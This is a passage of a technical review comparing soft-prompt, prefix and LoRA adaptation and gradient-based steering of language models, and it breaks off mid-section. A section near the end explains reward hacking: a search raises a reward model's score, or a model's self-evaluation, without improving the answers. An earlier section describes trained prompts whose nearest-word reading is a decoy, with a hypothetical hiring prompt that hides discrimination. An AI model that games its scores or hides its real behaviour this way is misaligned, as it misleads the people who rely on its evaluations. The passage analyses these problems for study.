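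They also report that a prompt-tuned T5 with under a billion parameters beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion, prompted with written examples. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using vectors instead of words, because the models were different and the trained prompts drew on a full labelled dataset, while GPT-3 had only the few examples that fit in its input.

Both papers report that trained vectors handle unfamiliar data better than fine-tuning does, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Lester and colleagues trained on questions about Wikipedia passages, where the two methods performed equally well, and then tested on six other question sets. Prompt tuning was 12.5 points better on school textbooks, but on the other five sets the differences ranged from +1.2 to −1.8 and averaged roughly zero. Li and Liang's summarisation results also favour trained vectors, but only slightly.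 When trained on news and tested on sport, the prefix scored 31.5 and fine-tuning 30.3.

### Newer models and harder tasks

LoRA became the standard method, even though the trend with size seemed to favor trained vectors. Belanec and colleagues note that people rarely choose anything other than LoRA.

This is partly because the SuperGLUE result didn't carry over to every task. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that prompt tuning does much worse than fine-tuning on difficult sequence labelling, such as tagging each word in a sentence, when the model has fewer than 10 billion parameters. P-Tuning v2 closes much of this gap by putting trained vectors at every layer, as prefix-tuning does.

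But *PrefixMemory-Tuning* finds that prefix-tuning consistently does worse than LoRA on three classification benchmarks, with a similar number of trained parameters. Averaged over six few-shot settings, the paper's proposed replacement beats LoRA by 8.1 points and prefix-tuning by 29.4 points, which puts ordinary prefix-tuning about 21 points behind LoRA. The researchers were promoting a new method and had an interest in the old one looking bad, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

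Their explanation is that the prefix and the input compete for attention. If every position gets equal attention, a 32-position prefix takes 24% of the attention with a 100-token input, enough to obscure some of the input. With a 4,000-token input, it takes 0.8% and has little effect. Trained keys can attract more than an equal share, so these percentages aren't hard limits, but a prefix that works at one input length may be too strong or too weak at another. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* adds that each prefix vector must both attract attention and set the direction of the output. That objection applies when one vector produces both the key and the value, but Li and Liang train the two separately.

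*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) adds that LoRA can change the feed-forward blocks, which many researchers suspect store factual knowledge, while prompts and prefixes typically leave them unchanged. It's also easy to make a LoRA update more powerful by raising its rank, whereas Li and Liang found that prefixes longer than 10 positions for tables or 200 for summaries performed slightly worse, even though the training loss kept falling.

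Prefixes still win some comparisons. *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on English data and tested them in other languages. Prefix-based methods beat LoRA on both models, by up to 4–6% on Llama, when LoRA was limited to rank 4 to match the number of trained parameters. This fits the 2021 pattern, since the test data was again unfamiliar. However, rank 4 is small for LoRA, and a user who cares about accuracy would have no reason to keep the rank that low.

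Training more parameters doesn't fully explain LoRA's advantage, either. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) used a drastically reduced form of LoRA to train Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on mathematics. Training 10,000 parameters raised the model's score on school word problems from 76% to 95%, and training just 196 preserved 87% of the improvement across six harder benchmarks. These figures aren't directly comparable with the supervised results for prefixes, because the training used reinforcement learning, which the paper finds much more effective at this scale than learning from worked answers. But they show that a very small change can be enough when the model already has most of the skill.

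It is hard to say how much of the gap between prefixes and LoRA comes from the methods and how much from careless baselines. According to Belanec and colleagues, papers on new soft-prompt methods often copy older methods' scores from earlier publications instead of rerunning them. Running every method under the same settings can also be unfair. The benchmark by Belanec and colleagues has a default learning rate of 0.00005 for all seven methods, while Lester and colleagues used 0.3 for prompt tuning, 6,000 times as high, though with a different optimiser.

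### Cartridges: a trained cache in place of a document

The most impressive results for trained prefixes come from using them to stand in for a long document, rather than to teach the model a task. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) trains prefixes for this purpose. To ask a model questions about a 100,000-token report, one would usually put the whole report in its input, which fills the cache with 100,000 keys and values per layer. A Cartridge is a much smaller cache, of perhaps 2,048 positions, intended to let the model give the same answers.

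The obvious way to train a prefix on a document is to have the model predict the document's text, token by token. With this training, the model memorised the text perfectly, using 107 times less memory than the full cache, but it answered questions badly if they required more than recitation.

Eyuboglu and colleagues fixed this with a recipe they call self-study:

1. Cut a chunk of 512 to 4,096 tokens from the document and put it in the model's input.
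2. Give the model one of five generic kinds of request, such as asking for a question about the text or a summary of it.
3. Let the model write both sides of a short conversation about the chunk.
4. Remove the chunk, insert the Cartridge, and train the Cartridge until the model's predictions on that conversation match the ones it made with the chunk in view.

Step 4 minimises

$$\sum_{(x,c)} \sum_{i} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p(\cdot \mid c, x_{<i}) \,\Big\|\, p_Z(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

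where $c$ is the chunk, $x$ the conversation, $Z$ the Cartridge, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are identical. The target is the model's full distribution over next tokens, which contains more information than the single token that appears in the conversation. On a test with medical records, LongHealth, this raised accuracy from 47.6% to 51.3% compared with ordinary next-token training on the same conversations.

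The starting point mattered more. Cartridges that began as random vectors reached 29.9% on LongHealth. Starting from the cache of an unrelated text, the Wikipedia page on gradients, gave 51.3%, and starting from the cache of the document's own opening gave 55.3%. Starting from a real cache also let Eyuboglu and colleagues train the keys and values directly, without the expansion network that Li and Liang needed. They kept the first position fixed because updating it made training unstable.

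Cartridges gave answers of the same quality as having the full text in the input, with 38.6 times less memory on average. The saving was up to 10 times on LongHealth and up to 100 times on questions about scientific papers. Cartridges can also cover documents too long for the model to read at once. One benchmark asks the model to translate from Kalamang, a language with few written sources, using a 484,000-token textbook, but Llama 8B can read only about 128,000 tokens. A Cartridge trained on the whole book beat the model given the first 130,000 tokens by 11 points on chrF, a measure of character overlap with a reference translation. It only matched the model given a 60,000-token version from which people had removed the irrelevant parts.

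The comparison with LoRA used the same conversations and the same amount of memory. On LongHealth, the best Cartridge scored 55.6% and the best LoRA 47.3%. The side effects differed more. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions unrelated to the document, accuracy with the Cartridge barely changed as its size grew from 0.15 to about 1 GB (54.7% to 54.3%), but with LoRA it fell to 45.3%. LoRA's starting score is 54.7% in the paper's main text and 60.0% in the appendix. If the appendix is right, a small LoRA reduced MMLU accuracy less than a small Cartridge did, and LoRA scored lower only at larger sizes.

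The largest LoRA in this comparison had a rank of 1,632, a hundred times the rank in the parameter count above. Few people would use LoRA that way, so the MMLU result is mainly evidence that prefixes can be very large without lowering the score much. Eyuboglu and colleagues say they don't know why.

This result is compatible with the finding that prefix-tuning fails on modern models, because the two uses are quite different. A Cartridge has hundreds or thousands of positions instead of a few dozen, is initialized from real text, and is trained to reproduce what the model can already do with the document in its context. Taking most of the attention away from a short question is not a problem, because a real document would do the same. Training takes about 30 minutes on eight H100 GPUs per document for Llama 8B, so it makes sense only for documents that many people will ask about.

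### Why the vectors don't read as words

Lester and colleagues tried to interpret trained prompts by finding the real tokens nearest to each vector. The five nearest tokens were often related, as with "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". The names of the answer classes also often appeared among the nearest tokens. Prompts trained on a yes-or-no question set in which about a fifth of the questions concerned nature and science had many neighbours like "science" and "engineering". However, the tokens made no sense when read in order.

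Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that even a perfectly sensible reading would prove nothing. They trained prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large, and added a penalty that pulled the vectors towards the embeddings of a text of their choice, $t$:

$$\min_P \; \mathcal{L}(P) + \gamma\, \frac{\lVert P - E(t)\rVert^2}{p}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the task, $p$ the number of vectors and $\gamma$ a small weight, usually 0.01. For $t$ they used 62 texts unrelated to the tasks, some of them instructions for other tasks and the rest random sentences from a training corpus.

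On four of the five tasks, the nearest tokens reproduced the unrelated text almost word for word (at least 94% overlap), and accuracy fell by no more than 2% relative to prompts without the penalty. Overlap and accuracy were both slightly worse on the fifth task. In one prompt for grading film reviews on a five-point scale, the nearest tokens spelled out a line of C++ code for keeping a number within a range. Its accuracy was 50.5%, compared with an average of 50.3% for prompts without the penalty.

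They also pulled prompts towards accurate descriptions of the tasks. If the nearest words were related to how a prompt works, accuracy should have fallen less, but it fell by about 1.5% in both cases.

This is possible because each token is the nearest one to infinitely many vectors, and a deep network can turn small differences in its input into large differences in its output. Training started at the embeddings of the unrelated text, and the vectors could solve the task without leaving the regions they started in. The results across model sizes also fit this explanation. On one task, the penalty lowered accuracy by 1.2% on the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% on the largest. However, when the prompt had only four vectors, the optimiser couldn't both solve the task and keep the vectors in those regions.

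This experiment shows that misleading prompts exist, though it took a deliberate penalty to make them match the wrong text so closely. The clusters that Lester and colleagues saw may well reflect something real, but nobody can tell from the words alone. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a prompt for ranking job applicants and shows customers a harmless reading of it, while the vectors discriminate against a minority. The experiment also explains why Akar's German-producing vectors stopped working once rounded to real tokens, since rounding keeps each vector's region but loses its position within that region. Prefix-tuning is even harder to interpret because there is no vocabulary of keys and values at layer 20 to compare with.

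### Prompt or small fine-tune?

Researchers don't agree on what to call these methods. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of prompting, lists prefix-tuning under "continuous prompts". *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the same method "prompt-based fine-tuning".

The case for counting trained prefixes as prompting rests on how the model runs. Lester and colleagues argue that prompt tuning changes only the model's input, while methods that insert trained layers change the model's function. Prefixes can also be swapped and combined like text. Li and Liang point out that a server can process requests from many users in one batch, each with a different prefix. Eyuboglu and colleagues joined two Cartridges, each trained separately on one company's annual report, and the model answered questions that needed both, much as if the two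 reports had been pasted into the prompt.

The case for calling trained vectors a form of fine-tuning starts with how they are made. Someone collects examples, runs gradient descent on the usual training objective, and has to watch for overfitting. No written prompt could produce the same activations. The mathematics also supports this view, at least for prefix-tuning. The terms that a prefix adds to the attention average are very close to a small neural network, with the keys as its first layer of weights and the values as its second. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* replaces the prefix with a trained matrix $M$, so that the attention output becomes $o_i + \phi(q_i)^\top M$, where $\phi$ is a fixed function. It would be odd to call this a prompt, since it adds no extra positions.

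Neither size nor reversibility settles how close a trained prefix comes to fine-tuning. A Cartridge of 8,192 positions for Llama 8B has about 537 million trained numbers, while the smallest useful LoRA updates have fewer than 200. An operator can remove a prefix, but can also remove a LoRA update that hasn't been merged into the weights.

If a line must be drawn between prompting and fine-tuning, it probably belongs between prompt tuning and prefix-tuning. The input vectors trained in prompt tuning pass through every layer, as a word would, while a key trained at layer 20 in prefix-tuning bypasses the 19 layers below it. But this difference in mechanism predicts behaviour poorly. A Cartridge falls on the fine-tuning side but acts like a document, because it was trained to match the model's own response to a document. A soft prompt trained on labelled film reviews falls on the prompting side,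 but it can learn any quirk of the dataset that lowers the loss, just as a fine-tuned model can.

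## Steering by the gradient of a score

Most of the methods so far need examples of the right answer, or at least its opening words. Judging the tone of a finished answer is usually easier than writing the ideal answer in advance, so another group of methods scores each answer and uses the gradient of that score to change the next attempt. The score can come from the frozen model itself or from a *reward model*, a separate model that gives responses numerical scores.

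Cai and colleagues coined the term "suffix gradient" in 2024 for SelfControl, a method of the first kind that they tested on chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Work from 2026 mostly uses scores from reward models or automatic tests instead.

### How SelfControl works

One of their examples starts from the message "The corner store, with your favorite candy, has new ownership." Left alone, the model may reply that this is sad. To get a happier reply, the program does the following:

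1. Run the message through the model and keep the keys and values from every layer, written $H$ below.
2. Sample several answers from $H$.
3. Place the evaluation suffix "Your response was happy. Yes or No?" after each answer, and read the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" as the next token.
4. Turn these into a score, and pick the answer with the highest one.
5. Backpropagate that answer's score to $H$.
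6. Move $H$ along the gradient and return to step 2.

The score compares only the two verdicts:

$$S = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\log P_{\text{Yes}} - \log P_{\text{No}}\big) = \frac{P_{\text{Yes}}}{P_{\text{Yes}} + P_{\text{No}}}$$

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.10 and "No" has 0.30, the score is 0.25. It doesn't matter that the model would most likely have written something else entirely. With $y^*$ as the best answer and $\gamma$ as the step size, the update in step 6 is

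$$H_{\text{new}} = H + \gamma\, \nabla_H S(y^*, H)$$

The program finds $\gamma$ by trial and error, in what Cai and colleagues call a line search. Their pseudo-code first scales the gradient to length one at every layer and position, so the gradient sets only the direction of the edit and $\gamma$ sets its size. The program tries one step size, generates a new answer from the edited activations and scores it. If the score has risen by more than a set threshold, the program keeps the edit. Otherwise it multiplies $\gamma$ by a fixed factor and tries again, and if no step size works, it stops. (The formulas edit keys and values, while the pseudo-code edits the hidden states at the same positions.)

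### What the suffix gradient measures

In step 5 the answer is already written, so the gradient shows how to change $H$ to make the model score the *same* answer as happier. This differs slightly from the aim, which is to make the model write a different answer.

The difference shows up in the mathematics. If $p(y \mid H)$ is the probability of answer $y$, the gradient of the average score has two parts:

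$$\nabla_H\, \mathbb{E}[S] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_H S(y, H)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[S(y, H)\, \nabla_H \log p(y \mid H)\big]$$

The first part is the change in the verdict on each answer. The second is the change in how likely the model is to write each answer, which is what steering is meant to affect. SelfControl follows only the first part, using a single answer.

This could still work, because the model reads and writes with the same activations. An edit that makes a gloomy reply look happy may also make the model write happier replies, or it may just change what the model takes the message to be about. The line search offers some protection against the second outcome by generating a fresh answer before accepting an edit, but it only checks that this answer gets a better verdict.

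In some of the published examples, the steered replies seem to change the subject. One prompt describes someone at the office using your favourite mug and leaving it dirty. Without steering, Llama 2's reply is a complaint about this. When SelfControl steers it from angry to peaceful, the reply opens with "Great!" and gives advice for someone who has lost a mug. Another calm reply gives Stephen King's real name as Richard Bachman, which is his pen name, though a model of this size can make that kind of mistake without steering.

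### Compressing the edits into a prefix

SelfControl has to search again for every input. To avoid this, Cai and colleagues train a *prefix controller*, a set of trained vectors at the input and at every layer, to reproduce the edits without any search. They start by running two rounds of SelfControl on 100 prompts, which gives up to 800 pairs of a prompt and its edited activations $H^*$. The training then minimises

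$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\lVert H_i^* - H_i^{\text{prefix}} \big\rVert^2$$

where $H_i^{\text{prefix}}$ is what the model computes for prompt $i$ with the prefix in place. No correct answers appear in this loss. The prefix only has to push the activations to where SelfControl left them.

Two filters remove bad training pairs. The first keeps a pair only if SelfControl's final answer scores higher than the original answer by some margin, with both scores computed using the unedited activations. This is sensible because the model might give any answer a high score if its activations were edited. The second filter drops pairs whose edited activations have grown too large, since large activations tend to hurt fluency.

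Restricting the vectors to the input layer raised toxicity from 0.314 to 0.377 on Llama 2 and from 0.259 to 0.278 on Mistral, so the vectors inside the network matter. Controllers can also be mixed. With equal weights on an "angry to peaceful" controller and an "afraid to calm" one, ratings of both anger and fear were relatively low.

### Results on toxicity, privacy and mathematics

In the toxicity test, models continue openings that tend to lead to offensive text, and an automatic classifier rates the continuations. In the privacy test, the prompt contains five examples of someone giving out a person's email address, followed by a request for another person's address. The mathematics test is GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

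| Test | No steering | Written prompt | SelfControl | Prefix controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Llama 2 7B | 0.440 | 0.415 | 0.285 | 0.314 |
| Toxicity, Mistral 7B | 0.427 | 0.452 | 0.282 | 0.259 |
| Toxicity, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.394 | 0.497 | 0.312 | 0.259 |
| Correct email addresses leaked | 58 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| GSM8K accuracy, Mistral 7B | 26.6% | 35.0% | 37.3% | 27.1% |
| Running time | 5.8 s | not reported | 54.6 s | 5.8 s |

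The toxicity results are good, and the text stayed fairly fluent. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose from 1.90 to 1.96 on Llama 2 and from 2.23 to 3.07 on Mistral. A competing method that alters the token probabilities directly reached a lower toxicity of 0.244 on Llama 3.1, but raised perplexity from 3.25 to 19.10. The written prompt, which told the model to be polite and never toxic, made two of the three models worse. Cai and colleagues attribute this to models following instructions poorly when continuing a text.

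The most striking result is that SelfControl cut the number of leaked addresses from 58 to zero. With a steering vector computed from contrasting prompts, the model still leaked 28. The unsteered model also gave the correct domain (the part after the @) 99 times, and with SelfControl it never did. But the test counts only leaks, so a garbled reply would score as well as a polite refusal.

SelfControl's 10.7-point gain over greedy decoding in mathematics is weaker than it looks, because a written prompt to think step by step gained 8.3 points with very little work. A decoding method that searches the model's less likely openings for reasoning scored 42.0%, well above SelfControl.

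The prefix controller gained half a point. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the small training set, and they may be right. Another, more basic problem is that correcting the arithmetic in one question doesn't help much with another, whereas much the same push might make a reply calmer for every prompt.

On general helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred SelfControl's answers to the original ones 52.2% of the time. With at most 500 prompts, the standard error is at least 2.2 points, so the result is indistinguishable from 50%. Fine-tuning the model on preference pairs built from SelfControl's outputs worked better than the steering.

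### Emotions, where a written prompt often wins

The goal for emotions was to tone them down, so lower scores are better, even for happiness. GPT-3.5 rated each answer from 0 (absent) to 5 (very strong). The "reading vector" in the table is a steering vector obtained from pairs of prompts that tell the model to pretend that it has or doesn't have an emotion.

| Emotion | No steering | System prompt | SelfControl | Prefix controller | Reading vector | Reading vector with neutral prompt |
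|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 1.56 | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.09 | 1.32 | 0.99 |
| Fear | 3.26 | 2.52 | 2.90 | 2.17 | 2.72 | 1.31 |
| Happiness | 4.60 | 1.73 | 3.99 | 4.11 | 2.87 | 2.04 |
| Surprise | 3.16 | 2.92 | 3.14 | 2.46 | 2.71 | 1.45 |
| Disgust | 2.69 | 2.21 | 2.79 | 2.19 | 2.50 | 1.70 |

The system prompt beat SelfControl on all five emotions. On happiness, the prompt cut the rating by 2.87 points, compared with 0.61 for SelfControl. On disgust, SelfControl did slightly worse than no steering at all, although the paper's text reports an improvement on every emotion.

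The prefix controller looks much better, with the lowest rating on anger, surprise and disgust among the main methods. However, it starts from a neutral prompt, something like "You are an assistant", which the other methods in the main comparison don't get. When the reading vector gets the same prompt in an appendix (last column), it beats the prefix controller on every emotion. Much of the prefix controller's advantage may therefore come from the neutral prompt. Cai and colleagues don't report results for that prompt alone, which would have shown how much it contributes.

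SelfControl also worked poorly for making emotions stronger. On the training prompts, the rating for "be happier" fell from 4.55 after the first round to 4.49 after the third, though it had little room to rise. The rating for "be more angry" fell from 2.04 to 2.00 despite having plenty of room to rise.

### Does the gradient do the work?

Three parts of SelfControl could each improve the answers. Changing the activations produces new answers, even under greedy decoding, which otherwise gives the same answer every time. The program selects among these answers by score. It also uses the gradient to choose the direction in which to change the activations.

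Cai and colleagues tested the direction by replacing the gradient with a random vector and leaving the step-size search in place. These are the toxicity scores:

| Model | No steering | Gradient | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.440 | 0.285 | 0.264 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.427 | 0.282 | 0.296 |

On Llama 2, random vectors worked better than the gradient and every other method in the paper's comparison. On Mistral, they achieved 90% of the gradient's improvement. Cai and colleagues attribute these results to the step-size search and concede that random perturbations may be enough to bring out a wanted behaviour. They give no error ranges, so the small differences between the two columns could be noise. Either way, this test provides no evidence that the direction of the gradient matters for toxicity.

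That leaves new answers and selection, which this experiment can't separate. It lacks two baselines. One is a random push with a fixed step and no scoring, which would show how much toxicity falls just from disturbing the model. The other is to sample ordinary answers from the undisturbed model, ask it the same yes-or-no question about each, and keep the best. The model could write roughly nine ordinary answers in the time SelfControl takes.

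Toxicity may also be unusually easy to reduce with random vectors, because the expected continuation is offensive and any disturbance to the model is likely to help. The privacy test has the same weakness, since a disturbance only has to break the pattern set by the five examples. Random vectors might be useless for maths problems, which require a correct answer, but nobody tested this.

The best evidence that the gradient's direction matters comes from a test in which Llama 2 13B classifies statements such as "[city] is in [country]" as true or false. Accuracy on plain statements rose from 91.7% to 97.7%. Selection among answers can't explain this gain, because the program used the first gradient once, without repeated rounds of sampling. On statements containing "not", accuracy barely changed, from 55.8% to 55.9%. This test also lacked a random vector for comparison, and a steering vector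 computed without gradients reached 95.5% on the plain statements.

A more convincing contrast comes from outside language models. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) steers a small network that moves through a grid and can reach its goal by an upper or a lower route. The network took the upper route with probability 0.43 when left alone, 0.45 with a random vector of tuned strength, and 0.82 with a vector built from gradients. The gradient follows the second part of the formula above, which describes which actions become more likely. The method adds the same vector in every situation, so it can't pick a lucky result for each input. This is a toy problem, but it shows that direction can matter a great deal when there is no per-input selection to compensate for a bad direction.

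### Choosing tokens with a reward model's gradient

Best-of-N samples N complete answers from the language model without steering it, then keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. This method is hard to beat, but it can only find answers that the language model would have written anyway.

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, try to get past that limit by replacing a few tokens of the answer while the model is writing it. They intervene where the model is unsure how to continue, which they measure by the entropy of its next-token probabilities $p_j$:

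$$\mathcal{H} = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Entropy is zero if one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. The entropy threshold is 1.5 for helpfulness and 2.0 for reasoning. With natural logarithms, 2.0 corresponds to an even choice among about seven tokens.

The text between two such uncertain points is a segment, and the program handles one segment at a time:

1. Write the segment with greedy decoding until the entropy passes the threshold.
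2. Score the segment with the reward model and backpropagate the score to the segment's first token.
3. Choose the replacement for that token that promises the largest rise in reward. Lin and Zhang call it a nudging token.
4. Write the segment again, starting from the nudging token.
5. Repeat until there are $S$ versions (eight in most of the experiments), keep the one with the highest reward and move on.

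Step 3 chooses the nudging token using the same straight-line estimate as discrete token search. If $g$ is the gradient of the reward with respect to the first token's embedding in the reward model, and $e_j$ is the embedding of token $j$, the nudging token is the one with the largest $e_j \cdot g$. The published formula has a minus sign, which would select the token that lowers the reward most. This is probably a notation error, since the method does find segments with higher rewards. The method requires the two models to share a vocabulary, and in each experiment they come from the same family.

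As in token search, the token with the largest estimate is often a bad one. The program writes out the segment and compares rewards, though it doesn't test a shortlist of replacements. The first version contains no nudge, so a bad token wastes time but is kept only if the resulting segment gets a higher reward. Reward models normally score complete answers, and their scores can be unreliable on unfinished text. Lin and Zhang rely on earlier work that found that segments cut at high-entropy points make enough sense on their own to be scored reliably.

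### Gradient guidance against best-of-64

The comparison with best-of-64 used Llama models with 8 and 3 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated helpfulness from 1 to 10 on 150 prompts. The reasoning tests were 100 questions from ARC-Challenge and 210 harder ones from MMLU-Pro.

| Test | Model alone | Best-of-64 | Gradient-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 8B | 8.03 | 8.67 | 8.75 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 84.0% | 92.8% | 94.3% |
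| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 44.1% | 52.5% | 54.0% |
| Helpfulness, 3B | 7.66 | 8.11 | 8.11 |
| ARC-Challenge, 3B | 80.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, 3B | 39.5% | 44.2% | 44.6% |

Lin and Zhang describe the 8B model's advantage in helpfulness as slight but reliable. When Gemini compared the two methods' answers directly, the gradient-guided answer won 45.3% of the time and lost 44.7%, or 68 wins and 67 losses on 150 prompts. The 8B model's reasoning gains are a little more solid because they are averages over four runs, but the 1.5-point gain on MMLU-Pro is still only about three questions.

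The time savings are much larger. On 100 MMLU-Pro questions, the method took 367 minutes and best-of-64 took 1,293. On ARC-Challenge, the times were 274 and 1,092 minutes. The method was slower on the short helpfulness answers, at 252 minutes against 201. Overall, it matches or slightly beats best-of-64, and on long answers it takes about a quarter to a third of the time.

Lin and Zhang also ran the control missing from the SelfControl experiments. They removed the gradient and had the model sample its own alternatives for each segment, with the reward model still choosing among them. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 93.0% on ARC-Challenge and from 54.0% to 52.9% on MMLU-Pro. Selection by segment therefore accounts for 9 of the 11 points gained over the unsteered model on ARC-Challenge and 8.8 of the 9.9 on MMLU-Pro. The remaining gain is about two questions on each test.

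Using the gradient can also reduce accuracy if other parts of the method are poorly chosen. When the program sampled the nudging token in proportion to its estimated benefit, instead of picking the token with the highest estimate, ARC-Challenge accuracy fell to 89.0%. Using the probability of the most likely token as the trigger, instead of entropy, gave 91.0%. Both are below the 93.0% reached without the gradient, though the gaps are small, at four and two questions out of 100.

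Still, the gradient does add something to selection. On a safety benchmark, where the model should refuse harmful requests, the failure rate was 54% for the model alone, 38% with selection but no gradient, and 26% with both. This fits the argument that gradients help most when good answers are rare among the model's own samples. Lin and Zhang also compared the average reward of all candidate segments on 50 MMLU-Pro prompts, including those later discarded. The average was higher with nudging tokens than with ordinary sampling. Selection can't raise the average of the whole pool, so the increase must come from the nudges.

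### Reward hacking

A higher reward is useful only if the reward model is accurate. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimisation raises the score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. For example, a reward model might give a high score to a confident, well-organised argument that ends in the wrong answer, and a sufficiently thorough search will find such an argument.

Lin and Zhang looked for this on MMLU-Pro by giving each method increasing amounts of computing time. When they raised N from 2 to 48 in best-of-N, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward kept climbing. When they raised the number of versions per segment from 1 to 8 in their own method, accuracy rose throughout and the reward levelled off.

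Lin and Zhang conclude that gradient guidance resists reward hacking better. The results are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the method searches less. It never compares more than eight versions of a segment, and its rewards never reach the range where best-of-N went wrong. Lin and Zhang give the small number of candidates as a reason for the resistance. If that is the whole reason, the gradient adds no protection, and someone using best-of-N could get similar protection by stopping earlier. The test omits the segment-by-segment version without gradients, which would have been the right comparison. It also stops at eight versions, so we don't know whether accuracy would fall with more.

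In principle, following the gradient of a score should make the score easier to hack, because the gradient points toward whatever raises it, including the judge's mistakes. Choosing real tokens and letting the frozen model write the rest protects against this by keeping the text close to something the model would produce. Editing activations removes part of that protection.

SelfControl is especially at risk of improving its score without improving its answers, because the same model writes and judges them. Its program accepts an edit only if the model's own evaluation improves, yet ratings from GPT-3.5, an outside judge, got worse for disgust and hardly changed for surprise. These results give little support to Cai and colleagues' argument that known problems with self-evaluation, such as a model's preference for its own text, mostly don't apply to their yes-or-no probe.

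A more recent method, *Latent Reward Steering* (2026), applies the reward gradient to activations during generation. It translates an activation into a sparse list of features, takes several steps that raise a reward model's score for those features, and translates only the resulting change in the features back, so errors in translating the original activation don't get into the model. But the reward model scores features rather than finished answers, so a step can raise the score before there is any text to check.

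### Vectors just before the output layer

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, address the problem of excessive steering directly, by charging a price for moving away from the original model. Their method, MISVO, leaves everything alone until the last step of the calculation. If $h_t$ is the final activation at position $t$ of the answer, and $W$ and $b$ are the weights that turn it into raw scores for the vocabulary, the steered probabilities are

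$$p_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W(h_t + u_t) + b\big)$$

Each position in the answer has its own vector $u_t$, which can only make some tokens at that position more likely and others less likely. It affects later text only by changing the words that come before it. The vectors don't change how the model processes the prompt, so the misreading of the dirty mug can't happen in the same way. The vector for the fifth token is the same whatever the first four are.

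MISVO doesn't backpropagate through the reward model. It estimates the gradient from a batch of $K$ sampled answers with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$:

$$g_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} (R_i - \bar{R}_i)\; W^\top\big(\mathbf{1}_{y_t^{(i)}} - p_t^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $\bar{R}_i$ is the average reward of the other answers in the batch, $p_t^{(i)}$ is the vector of token probabilities for answer $i$ at position $t$, and $\mathbf{1}_{y_t^{(i)}}$ is a vector with a 1 at the token the model generated and zeros elsewhere. Tokens become more likely if they come from better-than-average answers and less likely if they come from worse ones.

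Suppose two answers to "Good morning" begin with "Guten" and "Good" and have rewards of 0.9 and 0.1. Subtracting the other answer's reward from each gives $+0.8$ for "Guten" and $-0.8$ for "Good". Both answers started from the same probabilities, so the terms for those probabilities cancel, and $g_1 = 0.4\,(w_{\text{Guten}} - w_{\text{Good}})$, where $w$ is a token's row in $W$. Moving $u_1$ in this direction raises the raw score of "Guten" relative to "Good".

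This is the second part of the gradient that SelfControl leaves out. It needs only a number for each answer, so the reward can come from something with no gradient, such as running a program to see whether it passes its tests. It is noisy because every token in a good answer gets credit, including the irrelevant ones.

### The price of drifting

The price is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the steered and original token probabilities, which is zero when they match. Its exact gradient over a whole answer is awkward to estimate, because changing an early token changes all the text that follows. Entesari and colleagues use an approximation that is accurate for small vectors:

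$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{j \sim p}\big[(W u_t)_j\big]$$

The vector $u_t$ adds some amount to each token's raw score, and the penalty is half the variance of those amounts, with each token weighted by its original probability. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so the penalty is correctly zero. A penalty on the length of $u_t$ would be positive in that case, and it would treat all directions equally even though some change the output far more than others.

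For example, if a token has a probability of 0.5 and its raw score rises by 1, the penalty is 0.125 and the true divergence is 0.111, so the approximation is close. If a token has a probability of 0.001 and its score rises by 5, its probability increases to 0.13. The penalty is then 0.012, but the true divergence is 0.51, about forty times as much. The approximation therefore badly underestimates the divergence when a rare token's score rises sharply. Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is only local and offers no guarantee for large interventions.

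Each update combines the two parts:

$$u_t \leftarrow u_t + \eta\,\big(g_t - \lambda \bar{F}_t u_t\big)$$

The program computes the matrix $\bar{F}_t$ once, by averaging the variance calculation over the first batch of answers, when all the vectors are still zero. The step size $\eta$ is 0.1 and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 1. After 16 rounds of 16 answers, or 32 rounds of 32 for the two larger models, the program returns the best answer from any round.

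In a test of 500 open-ended prompts, MISVO had a higher average reward than best-of-N on all four models when both generated the same number of answers. It scored 9.29 against 8.70 on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, and 10.25 against 9.81 on the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. On Llama 3 8B, AISP scored higher than MISVO (11.07 against 10.80). AISP is an earlier method that adds random changes to the same vectors and gives more weight to the ones that earn high rewards.

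The programming test used 120 problems and measured the share of unit tests passed. MISVO led the next-best method by 3.6 points on the smallest model and 1.9 points on the second smallest. The paper counts Llama 3 8B as a third lead, but MISVO and best-of-N both scored 73.3% there.

The direction of the updates does seem to matter here. On the smallest model, the average reward of each new batch rose as the search went on. Selection could produce a better best answer, but it wouldn't improve the average of a fresh batch. To see what the penalty adds, Entesari and colleagues measured drift on 100 prompts with the same model:

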